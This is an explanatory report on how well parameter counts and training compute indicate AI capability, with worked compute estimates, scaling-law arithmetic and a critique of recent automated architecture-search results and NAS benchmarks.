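# How Reliably Parameter and Compute Counts Indicate AI Capability When Architectures Are Searched, Compressed or Rebuilt

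## What the two counts measure and why they have tracked capability

People usually describe the size of an AI model by its parameter count, which is the number of learned values it stores, and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to learn those values. Forecasters extrapolate from both, and the European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to training compute. Both serve as indirect indicators of capability because, over roughly the past decade, models with more parameters and more training compute have mostly done better at the tasks people set them.

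That regularity holds only while developers keep building models in similar ways. They can instead use automated search to design a network, replace one kind of building block with another, or shrink and rework a model after training. Any of these can change capability without a matching change in the counts. How far capability can change this way depends on what each count includes and how operations contribute to capability.

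### Parameters, tokens and operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large number of numeric values, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

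A network makes each prediction in a forward pass. Layer after layer, it multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the products, and the last layer's results are turned into probabilities. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with P parameters needs about 2P floating-point operations (FLOP) per token.

The abbreviation "FLOP" causes confusion because it refers to different quantities. Papers on architecture search mostly use "FLOPs" for the number of operations in a single forward pass on one input, while laws and forecasts use "FLOP" for the total over a training run. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 7.6 billion operations per token for the forward pass and about 7.5 × 10²² for the training run. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler calculate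 that one Nvidia A100 processor, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training takes more computation than prediction because each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it must also calculate how the error would change with the intermediate values passed between layers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the total at 6 operations per parameter per token, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass.

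This calculation assumes that every parameter is used on every token. A mixture of experts passes each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. Convolutional image networks instead apply the same parameters repeatedly across the picture, so the number of operations depends on the size of the image as much as on the parameter count.

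### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods. One works from the architecture. For large dense transformers (the transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and "dense" means that every parameter is active) the approximation is

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The Commission works it through on anonymous models. Its Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

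The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, and that part grows with the length of the text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and for about 5% of the time on passages of 131,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, which is close enough for most purposes. The Commission's test of when a model is "large" enough to use the formula is odd, because it requires only that the parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the context, and any billion-parameter model passes. The derivation behind the test, in the 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, compares context length with the network's width, which is in the thousands. A model trained mainly on very long texts would therefore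 need the detailed count even if it passes the Commission's test.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, meaning the share of peak speed they reached. The Commission's Model H used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so N × L is about 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, the product is a little over 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

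Utilization is the main uncertainty in an estimate based on chip-hours. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, and across that range the same chip-hours would give anything from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³. The estimate for Model H may be far off. The model has 1 billion parameters, so 6PD would reach 6.5 × 10²³ only with about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest figure among the Commission's other examples. Perhaps the chips ran far below half their peak speed, or perhaps many of the hours went to work other than plain passes over training text. The guidelines don't give a token count for the model, so the reason can't be determined from them. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in their sample, and they recommend that developers report both.

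The Commission's seven language models, side by side, already pull the two counts apart.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
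| H | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Model A has the most parameters of the seven models but used the least training compute. Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters, yet it took 1.7 times as much compute to train because it trained on eleven times as many tokens. Seven small models prove nothing about the field at large, but they show that anyone ranking models by size has to say whether they mean parameters or compute. The D in the formula counts every token processed, including repeats, so all 164 of Model G's passes through the same 61 billion tokens count in full.

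### From compute to loss

The link between these counts and capability runs through loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Loss is the average penalty for the probabilities the network gave to the tokens that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, parameters or data, and in its simplest form it reads

L = E + A / C^a

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text itself is unpredictable. A is a constant, and a is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the rest of the loss, the reducible part, falls as compute C grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers at a range of sizes and fitted an exponent of 0.093. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19%, and halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700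 times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but compute is useful for forecasting because they do so regularly.

A law in compute alone assumes that the developer divided the compute sensibly between parameters and tokens. A fuller formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 and which goes by the name of their Chinchilla model, keeps the two apart:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

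The formula predicts a loss of about 2.04 for Model A and about 2.18 for Model C, so the model with less compute has the lower predicted loss. This is only an illustration, because the real models trained on different data and Model C's 60,000 tokens per parameter is far above the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Still, it shows that ranking by compute can put two models of the same basic architecture in the wrong order if their developers split the compute differently between parameters and training tokens.

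The same formula explains why the two counts agreed for so long. Loss is lowest for a given compute budget when parameters and training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute. When developers followed this rule, models trained with more compute nearly always had more parameters, so either count could be used to rank them. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run have reason to train it far longer, which increases compute without increasing parameters.

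### From loss to tasks

Compute predicts loss more reliably than loss predicts the skills people want from a model. Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates strongly with loss and less strongly with scores aggregated over many tasks, though still well enough to forecast benchmark averages. They write that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

Some of this comes from how loss and benchmark scores are calculated. Loss is averaged over a vast number of tokens, and it falls slightly when the model gives the right token a slightly higher probability. A benchmark usually marks each answer right or wrong, so a model can improve for a long time before its score changes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) followed models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters through training and found that accuracy on downstream tasks was much noisier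 than loss. Scoring the same tasks by the probability the models gave to the correct text generally produced smoother curves.

Tasks also differ in difficulty and in the scale at which models improve on them, and an average hides much of this variation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale before it got better. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups tasks whose difficulty changes with scale in similar ways, extrapolates from the groups that scale predictably, and maps the result back to the full set. Its predictions for a model with 70 billion parameters had an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks.

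Forecasts from the counts alone are less accurate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of one model's training and used them to predict its benchmark accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Predictions from loss and from compute were each off by nearly 6 percentage points on average, while those from a measure tuned to the particular task were off by 2.4. Loss and compute each have the same value for every task, so they cannot show that a model is improving faster at one task than at another.

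Developers can also train a model for a specific task. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a score of 80% once required about 34 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues cite work in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% after further training on well-chosen synthetic problems, using about 2% of the original training compute. Such a gain is good evidence that the two counts are poor indicators of any one skill, but weak evidence of a gain in general capability, because smaller models improved this way seem less flexible than larger ones across other subjects.

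How well compute explains performance depends heavily on which models one compares. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and regressed their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those of major developers. But at the frontier, the same regression attributes 77% of the best early model's performance to compute, and 88% of the best late model's.

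The 32% is a share of the differences among many models, while the 88% is a share of one model's fitted score, so they are different kinds of quantity. They are still consistent, because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period. That growth outweighed the differences in efficiency, even though models from a single developer could differ by a factor of 41 in how well they turned compute into score. A model with a thousand times the compute of another will nearly always be the better one, but a threefold difference is not much of a guide.

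### Constant factors and changed exponents

Training methods are usually compared by compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. Gundlach and colleagues define CEG as a function f of the old method's compute. If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with compute C / f(C). A single multiplier, such as "three times more efficient", is the value of f at one chosen C. The function is undefined where one of the methods stops improving, because no amount of compute would then make their performance equal.

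Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the training method's efficiency relative to a stated reference method. For example, a developer who uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The choice of reference matters because the same series of models can show rapid gains against an old method and none against a recent one.

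Whether f stays the same at every scale decides how much trouble a new method causes for anyone relying on compute. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as A / C^a and the new one's as B / C^b. Setting the losses equal and solving gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b), with k = (A/B)^(1/b)

If the two exponents are equal, f does not depend on C and is a constant k. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the new method shifts the whole curve sideways. Compute then still ranks models reliably. If everyone adopts the method, the order does not change. If only some do, an observer who knows k can multiply the adopters' compute by k before comparing models.

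If the new method has the larger exponent, no single correction works at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the transformer in language modelling, and 0.093 for the transformer. With those values f grows as C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The error grows faster for a regulator, who sees the transformer's budget rather than the LSTM's. A correction that is right at one transformer budget is too small by a factor of 2.4 at ten times that budget and by a factor of 6 at a hundred times. The experiments covered only networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and should not be read as a forecast for the largest models.

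In practice the cases are harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a transformer with several components reverted to older forms. Its exponent was 0.089, and they treat the difference from 0.093 as negligible. It is negligible on small runs, but over a millionfold increase in compute it would multiply the gain by about 1.8. A gain can also depend on scale without a change in the exponent. Developers moved from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the calculated advantage of doing so first shrinks as scale increases, then grows.

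### Why governments chose compute

Heim and Koessler advise against regulating effective compute for now, although it looks like the better quantity, because somebody would have to choose the performance measure, a developer could game that measure, and the result would come only after training. They think no other metric combines the practical merits of plain training compute. A developer can calculate 6PD from its plans before training, so legal duties can apply before a model exists. A cloud provider can check the chip-hours without seeing the architecture or the data. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps the burden on companies that can afford it. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, they estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. Parameters are easy to count too, but a mixture of experts can add many of them without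 adding as much capability, and pruning can remove them without reducing capability. The European Commission chose compute partly because it combines parameters and data in one number, while conceding that it is an "imperfect proxy". Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter, followed by capability tests. They also consider a compute threshold hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, provided that the architecture and training algorithm stay the same.

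## How automated architecture search works and what it has gained

In automated architecture search, a program proposes network designs, tests them and keeps the best. It is hard to tell how much the resulting designs improve a model, because the tests use little compute and give noisy results, and because many searches change the training settings along with the design.

### The search loop

Every search starts from a search space, the set of designs it may consider. If a network has six positions and the engineer allows five operators at each, the space holds 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. The search then repeatedly proposes a design, estimates how good it is, and uses the estimate to decide which designs to keep and build on. When the budget runs out, the developers train the few most promising designs in full and compare them on data the search never used.

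Most of the compute in a search goes to estimating how well each candidate design performs. To save compute, searches usually train each candidate briefly, at a small size or on little data, and some use zero-cost proxies, which score networks without training them. These estimates are noisy, and a search is especially vulnerable to noise because it picks the highest of many scores. If a thousand designs are equally good, the one with the best score is just the luckiest, and its score will probably fall when someone measures it again. A gain from a search therefore needs a second measurement on fresh data, preferably at the model size the developer cares about.

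### How search became cheaper

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) traces the modern methods to Zoph and Le, who in 2017 trained one network, the controller, to propose designs for others. They trained each proposed network and used its accuracy as the controller's reward, a form of reinforcement learning. The resulting designs rivaled hand-made ones, but the search took a very large amount of compute because each reward required a training run.

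Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs instead of using a controller. It makes a small change to one of the better designs, trains the result and drops another member of the population. Building on good designs wastes fewer training runs than random sampling, but the advantage can be modest. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 500 designs each, evolution reached 71.8% accuracy, reinforcement learning 71.7% and random sampling 71.0%.

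Weight sharing made a much larger difference. The developer trains one big network that contains every operator allowed at each position. Each candidate is a part of that network and inherits its parameters, so it can be tested without being trained separately. On CIFAR-100, Jeong and colleagues list 9.5 GPU-hours for a weight-sharing method called GAEA and 285 for their own search, which trains candidates separately, although the two used different processors.

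Weight sharing was unreliable at first. In the comparison by Yoshimura and colleagues, two early methods, ENAS and DARTS, chose designs with only 14% and 16% accuracy, far below random sampling. How well a candidate performed with the big network's parameters was evidently a poor guide to how well it would perform alone. Later versions found the best design in the space, which scored 73.5%. A standard hand-made network scored 70.9%, so even a perfect search of that space could gain only 2.6 points.

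Human engineers had designed the search space, and researchers next tried to overcome its limits. Yoshimura and colleagues extract reusable components from existing source code, let a conventional algorithm choose the broad direction of each change, and use a language model only to fill in the details. They report gains of 0.7 to 2.7 points over earlier methods on three image benchmarks. Other groups use the language model for much more of the work.

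### Genesys: a ladder of model sizes

In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) used language models to search for better language-model designs. Their system, Genesys, searches for a new block, the piece of code that a language model repeats layer after layer. It starts from five human designs, including the GPT transformer and Mamba2, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones.

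Genesys breaks each block into a tree of smaller units. A language model with access to 297 papers proposes replacing a unit, merging units from two designs or, occasionally, starting from scratch. A second model reviews the proposal, and others plan and write the code. Automatic checks then test whether the block runs, learns and avoids using future tokens.

Genesys writes code one unit at a time because this takes fewer attempts than writing a whole block at once. Suppose a block has ten units and the model writes each correctly 70% of the time. It would write the whole block correctly in a single attempt about 3% of the time, so it would need about 35 attempts at the full block. If it kept each unit that passed the checks and retried only the failures, it would need about 14 attempts at single units. In a test on 100 proposals, Genesys produced valid code for 92%, about 86 percentage points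 more than direct prompting.

Genesys saves compute by testing many designs at small sizes and few at large ones. The plan allowed 1,000 trials of models with 14 million parameters, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens, but only five of models with 350 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The search produced 1,162 designs, of which 1,062 completed training and testing. Feedback from these experiments helped the search. Over the first 500 designs, the population's average benchmark score rose by 5.9 points, compared with 1.7 points when Genesys chose designs without using experimental results.

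The comparison with human designs is less impressive. Cheng and colleagues trained the five best Genesys designs and five human designs at 350 million parameters and tested them on nine benchmarks. Genesys designs scored highest on six, but each of the five won only one or two. If all ten models were equally good and the tests were independent, the Genesys group would still win six or more about a quarter of the time.

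The averages show almost no gain. The best Genesys design, a transformer with modified attention, scored 61.81%, and the GPT transformer scored 61.78%. The five Genesys designs averaged 60.2%, and the five human designs averaged 60.8%. Genesys can therefore write working designs that perform about as well as good human ones at this size, which is an achievement in automation, but these results are not evidence of a gain that parameter and compute counts don't reflect.

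### ASI-ARCH: 1,773 experiments on linear attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-ARCH, searched for better forms of linear attention, starting from DeltaNet, a human-designed version. The computation ordinary attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

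In each round, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top fifty, and notes on past experiments and relevant papers. The model writes a modified design, which the system trains at 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. The design's score is the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and another language model's rating of its novelty, efficiency and elegance. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the design leaks information about future tokens.

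Of 1,773 experiments, 1,350 beat DeltaNet at the smallest size. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 passed, which is the headline number of improved designs. This second test was quite weak because each model was trained on 1 billion tokens, or about three per parameter, when the usual advice for efficient training is around twenty. Only five designs went on to the largest test, at 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens.

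At that size, the best of the five averaged 52.01% over 14 accuracy tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. Xu and colleagues describe its 0.97-point gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's. The ratio is correct, but Mamba2's gain is only 0.34 points, and differences this small may be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.07 points.

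The size of the gain also depends partly on which tests are counted. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the eight accuracy tests that ASI-ARCH had used during the search, but by 0.29 points on six new tests. Such a drop would be expected if the search had partly selected designs that were lucky on the familiar tests. The evidence for the best design is stronger on perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.77, about 7% lower than DeltaNet's 17.00, while Mamba2's was 2% lower.

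In Xu and colleagues' speed tests, the finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. All the models were compared after training on the same number of tokens, not for the same computing time. DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the time the finalists took. Unoptimized code may explain some of the slowdown, but the added routes and gates also require extra operations. A careful count of operations would account for the part of the gain that comes from them.

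Xu and colleagues also found that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they concluded that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. However, any search that beats a fixed baseline at a steady rate will produce this pattern, even if its best design never improves. Average loss and benchmark scores among the top fifty designs kept improving late in the search, which is better evidence for their conclusion. The team also ran two shorter searches with a different language model, which progressed at similar rates.

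Using a language model, Xu and colleagues traced 52% of the ideas to published papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, only 7% of the ideas came from neither source, and the most common additions were gates and convolutions. When the system applied its findings to three other kinds of linear-time network at 340 million parameters, scores rose by 0.14 points for HGRN2, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA had started about two points behind the other two, so its larger gain mostly brought it level with them.

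### Letting an agent build the search space

AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, divides the search between a language model and an evolutionary algorithm. The language model first proposes and tests up to 160 designs for a particular task. It then splits the best one into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. This creates a bounded search space, which the evolutionary algorithm explores in another 160 trials. In each phase, candidates train for 30% of the planned time, and the eight most promising then train in full.

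AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of the 17 test tasks, which include classifying photographs, heart signals and satellite data, tagging sounds and solving a physics equation. Most of that success came from the first phase, where the language model's design was already ahead on 10 tasks. The evolutionary phase improved most of the designs further, with the largest gain on images projected onto a sphere, where error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%.

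Those results are from single runs, and the gain was smaller when the experiment was repeated. Over ten runs of the sphere task, average error fell from 47.4% to 45.2%, so the headline result was a lucky one. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks this way and found a statistically significant benefit from the evolutionary phase on three.

The search space mattered more than the search algorithm. On a task with tiled photographs, random sampling of 160 designs from the agent's space gave an error of 11.3%. Random sampling of 1,000 designs from einspace, a broad space that researchers built from basic operations, gave 69.1%. A language model can therefore help a search even when it does none of the searching, by removing most of the bad designs in advance.

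AgentNAS's designs often had more parameters than GAEA's, so Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of parameter count by rerunning three tasks with GAEA's count as the limit.

| Task | Design | Parameters (millions) | Forward-pass FLOPs (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | GAEA | 4.9 | 1.42 | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AgentNAS, with ceiling | 4.1 | 0.51 | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | AgentNAS, no ceiling | 26.0 | 3.51 | 15.5% |
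| Satellite | GAEA | 3.4 | 0.11 | 12.5% |
| Satellite | AgentNAS, with ceiling | 3.3 | 0.003 | 9.4% |
| Satellite | AgentNAS, no ceiling | 54.7 | 0.05 | 10.9% |

On the satellite task, the design found under the ceiling made fewer errors than GAEA's with about 3% of the operations, and fewer than a design with 17 times its parameters. The third task, detecting cosmic rays in telescope images, followed the same pattern. On narrow tasks, a design with far fewer parameters or operations can therefore perform better. The satellite design succeeded partly because it uses a transformation suited to data that vary over time, which has no obvious use in a general language model. Jeong and colleagues did not test large or text-generating models.

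### Separating the design from the tuning

A search that can edit a whole training program may gain more from a better learning rate than from a better design. AgentNAS lets the language model choose both the design and the training settings. To separate the two effects, Jeong and colleagues retrained its final designs with einspace's settings. AgentNAS's lead over einspace shrank from 27.7 points to 7.5 on the sphere task, but only from 28.8 to 19.3 on the tiled photographs, where the design explained much more of the lead. This test is somewhat harsh on AgentNAS, which had picked its designs to suit its own settings.

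Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of architecture changes from that of hyperparameter tuning. A coding agent edited the training program of a small transformer, trained the model for five minutes and kept the change if the loss fell, repeating this about 100 times per search. In a control condition, the same agent could change only hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. The study included 3,106 training runs across English text, proteins and SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters.

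The results depended on the kind of data. On English, the unmodified model reached 1.153 bits per byte, a measure of loss. Tuning alone lowered this to 1.147, and the agent that could also change the design reached 1.123. Wijaya therefore credits design changes with 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, tuning alone reached 0.581, while the agent that could also change the design did worse, at 0.586. Changing the design gained nothing and probably used up trials that would have been more useful for tuning. On proteins, the differences were too small to separate the two effects.

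The 81% includes any benefit from tuning that works only with the new design, and it is based on just five unrestricted searches and three tuning-only ones. The five-minute limit also favors designs that run faster on the particular processor, because they can process more text in that time, so some of the "architecture" gain may be a gain in speed. The total improvement on English was only 2.6%.

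Wijaya also tested whether the discoveries would transfer to other data. The agent had settled on different designs for each of the three kinds of data, but all 41 of its changes worked on the other kinds with a loss of less than 1%. He concludes that the improvements are general and that the designs differed because of the order in which the agent happened to try things.

The 1% allowance is too loose to establish this. On proteins, all the study's conditions scored within 0.3% of each other, so almost any reasonable design would have passed. When Wijaya trained the protein design on English, it did 0.8% worse than the English design, a loss equal to about 30% of the agent's total gain on English. The experiment shows that the changes do little harm elsewhere, but not that their benefits carry over in full.

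*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning cut loss on a similar task from 2.847 to 2.681 bits per byte in 101 overnight runs, but the study lacks a control like Wijaya's. The agent added two layers and a normalization step, but it also changed the learning rate, weight decay and gradient clipping, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the design. The work itself is also open to doubt, because Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose parameters Anthropic has not released, and they list "Claude AI" as an author employed by DeepMind. The result needs independent confirmation before it can count as evidence.

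### What a search costs

These searches are cheap. AgentNAS cost an average of $58 per task, with $13 going to the language model and $45 to renting processors. Wijaya spent about $250 on all 3,106 runs. ASI-ARCH was much bigger, at about 20,000 GPU-hours. At the optimistic price of $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler use for an H100, it would have cost $36,000, or about half a percent of their $7 million estimate for a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

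The searches use much more compute than fully training one of the models they test. AgentNAS can test 320 candidates at 30% of full training each, which equals 96 full runs unless its time limit cuts them short. For ASI-ARCH, the formula 6PD gives roughly 1.1 × 10²¹ operations over its three stages, about nine times the compute needed to train one finalist at 1.3 billion parameters. Search takes a small share of the total compute only when a developer searches with small models and uses the result in a very large one.

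ASI-ARCH also shows how hard it is to estimate a search's compute. At half of peak speed, its 20,000 GPU hours would amount to about 1.1 × 10²² operations on A100s or 3.6 × 10²² on H100s. These figures are ten and thirty times the 6PD estimate, whereas Erben and colleagues found an average factor of 1.4 between estimates from hardware hours and from 6PD. Very small models leave most of a processor idle, and the hours also cover testing and failed runs. Anyone who wants to count search in a model's training compute would first have to choose a method.

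### Whether small-model gains survive in large models

Searching with small models is useful only if the designs it finds keep their advantage as models grow. ASI-ARCH provides the most evidence on this, and the evidence is mixed. About 70% of the designs chosen for retesting at 340 million parameters passed, and all five finalists were at least slightly ahead of DeltaNet at 1.3 billion. But the advantage seems to shrink with size. In one of the shorter searches, at 20 million parameters, the best accuracy on eight benchmarks was 2.9 points above DeltaNet's, while the best finalist at 1.3 billion led by 1.5 points on the same benchmarks. These were different designs, and the smaller models answered only 500 questions per benchmark, so luck may account for some of the drop.

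Training designs for longer can change their ranking, even when their size stays the same. Wijaya took 20 random designs for SMILES and trained each for five minutes and then for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. At that level of agreement, short runs can weed out poor designs, but they often misorder good designs that perform similarly, as the finalists of a search usually do.

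The gap to the largest models is far greater. A 1.3-billion-parameter finalist took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, so a run of 10²⁵ is about 85,000 times larger. Over that range, a slight difference in scaling exponents could multiply the gain or eliminate it, and tests at three small sizes are too noisy to show which. A developer could find out by training the finalists at full scale, but five runs of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $35 million, nearly a thousand times as much as ASI-ARCH's entire search.

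## How well the counts rank designs inside a search

Architecture-search benchmarks are a better test of whether bigger designs are generally better than ordinary search results are. To build a benchmark, researchers train every design in a search space and record its accuracy, parameter count and forward-pass FLOPs. Anyone can then rank the designs by either count and see how closely that ranking matches the ranking by accuracy. Ordinary search results are a poor test because researchers train only some of the possible designs and report mainly the winners.

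### How researchers build a benchmark

NAS-Bench-101, which covers 423,624 image networks, was the first such benchmark, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022). Training that many networks is possible only because each is small. The networks also share most of their structure. Each repeats a small group of connected operators, called a cell, inside the same outer skeleton, and only the cell varies between networks.

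NAS-Bench-201 is smaller and has become the usual benchmark for testing search methods. Its cell has six connections, each with one of five operators, which gives 15,625 designs. Only 6,466 of these are distinct, because different choices can produce equivalent networks (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021, *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*). The benchmark holds results for every design on three sets of small images after 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, so researchers can test a search method by looking up accuracies instead of training networks. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) runs a search with 200 evaluations in about five seconds on an ordinary processor.

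Su, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Architecture Sampling with Monto-Carlo Tree Search*, built NAS-Bench-Macro from networks without repeated cells. Each network has eight variable layers, and each layer independently takes one of three blocks. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, which yield 3,969 distinct networks. They trained each network three times from different random starting points and averaged the accuracies.

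### What a rank correlation means

Rank correlations compare two orderings and ignore the size of the gaps. They run from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. Take five made-up networks:

| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 68% | 65% | 72% | 70% |
| Rank by parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
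| Rank by accuracy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation, ρ, uses the difference d between each network's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 5. Network A has the same rank in both orders and the other four are each one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's correlation, τ, is the number of pairs ranked the same way in both orders, minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The five networks make ten pairs, and only B–C and D–E are ranked differently, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that the larger of two randomly chosen networks is the more accurate one 80% of the time. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations usually have different values for the same data, so a Spearman figure from one study can't be compared with a Kendall figure from another.

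### Where the two counts agree and where they part

On NAS-Bench-201, parameter and compute counts rank designs almost identically. Touayouch and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.996 between them. This is because every design has the same wiring and repeats its cell throughout the network, so a given convolution adds the same number of parameters and the same number of operations whichever of the six positions it occupies.

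Parameter and compute counts are both useful guides to how designs rank within a search. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.73 and a Kendall correlation of 0.55 between parameter count and accuracy on CIFAR-100. With that Kendall correlation, and ignoring ties, the design with more parameters would be the more accurate of two about 78% of the time.

On NAS-Bench-Macro, FLOPs rank networks by accuracy better than parameter counts do. Su and colleagues report a Spearman correlation with accuracy of 0.66 for FLOPs and 0.32 for parameters. The Kendall correlations are 0.56 for FLOPs and 0.22 for parameters. The latter means that the network with more parameters is more accurate in only about 61% of pairs.

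The layout of these networks explains much of the difference. From one stage to the next, the image halves in height and width while the number of channels doubles. A block in the last stage has roughly 15 times as many parameters as the same block in the first stage, but it performs about as many operations because it runs over a sixteenth as many positions. The parameter count therefore depends mostly on the late layers. The most accurate network in the benchmark omits the last block, which removes many parameters but few operations.

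Whether parameters or FLOPs rank designs better depends on what the designer is free to change. Su and colleagues conclude that adding FLOPs contributes more to accuracy than adding parameters, but that doesn't hold in general. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 for parameters and only 0.51 for FLOPs in the NATS-Bench "size space", a set of 32,768 networks that have the same operators and wiring but different layer widths.

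### Whether purpose-built proxies do better

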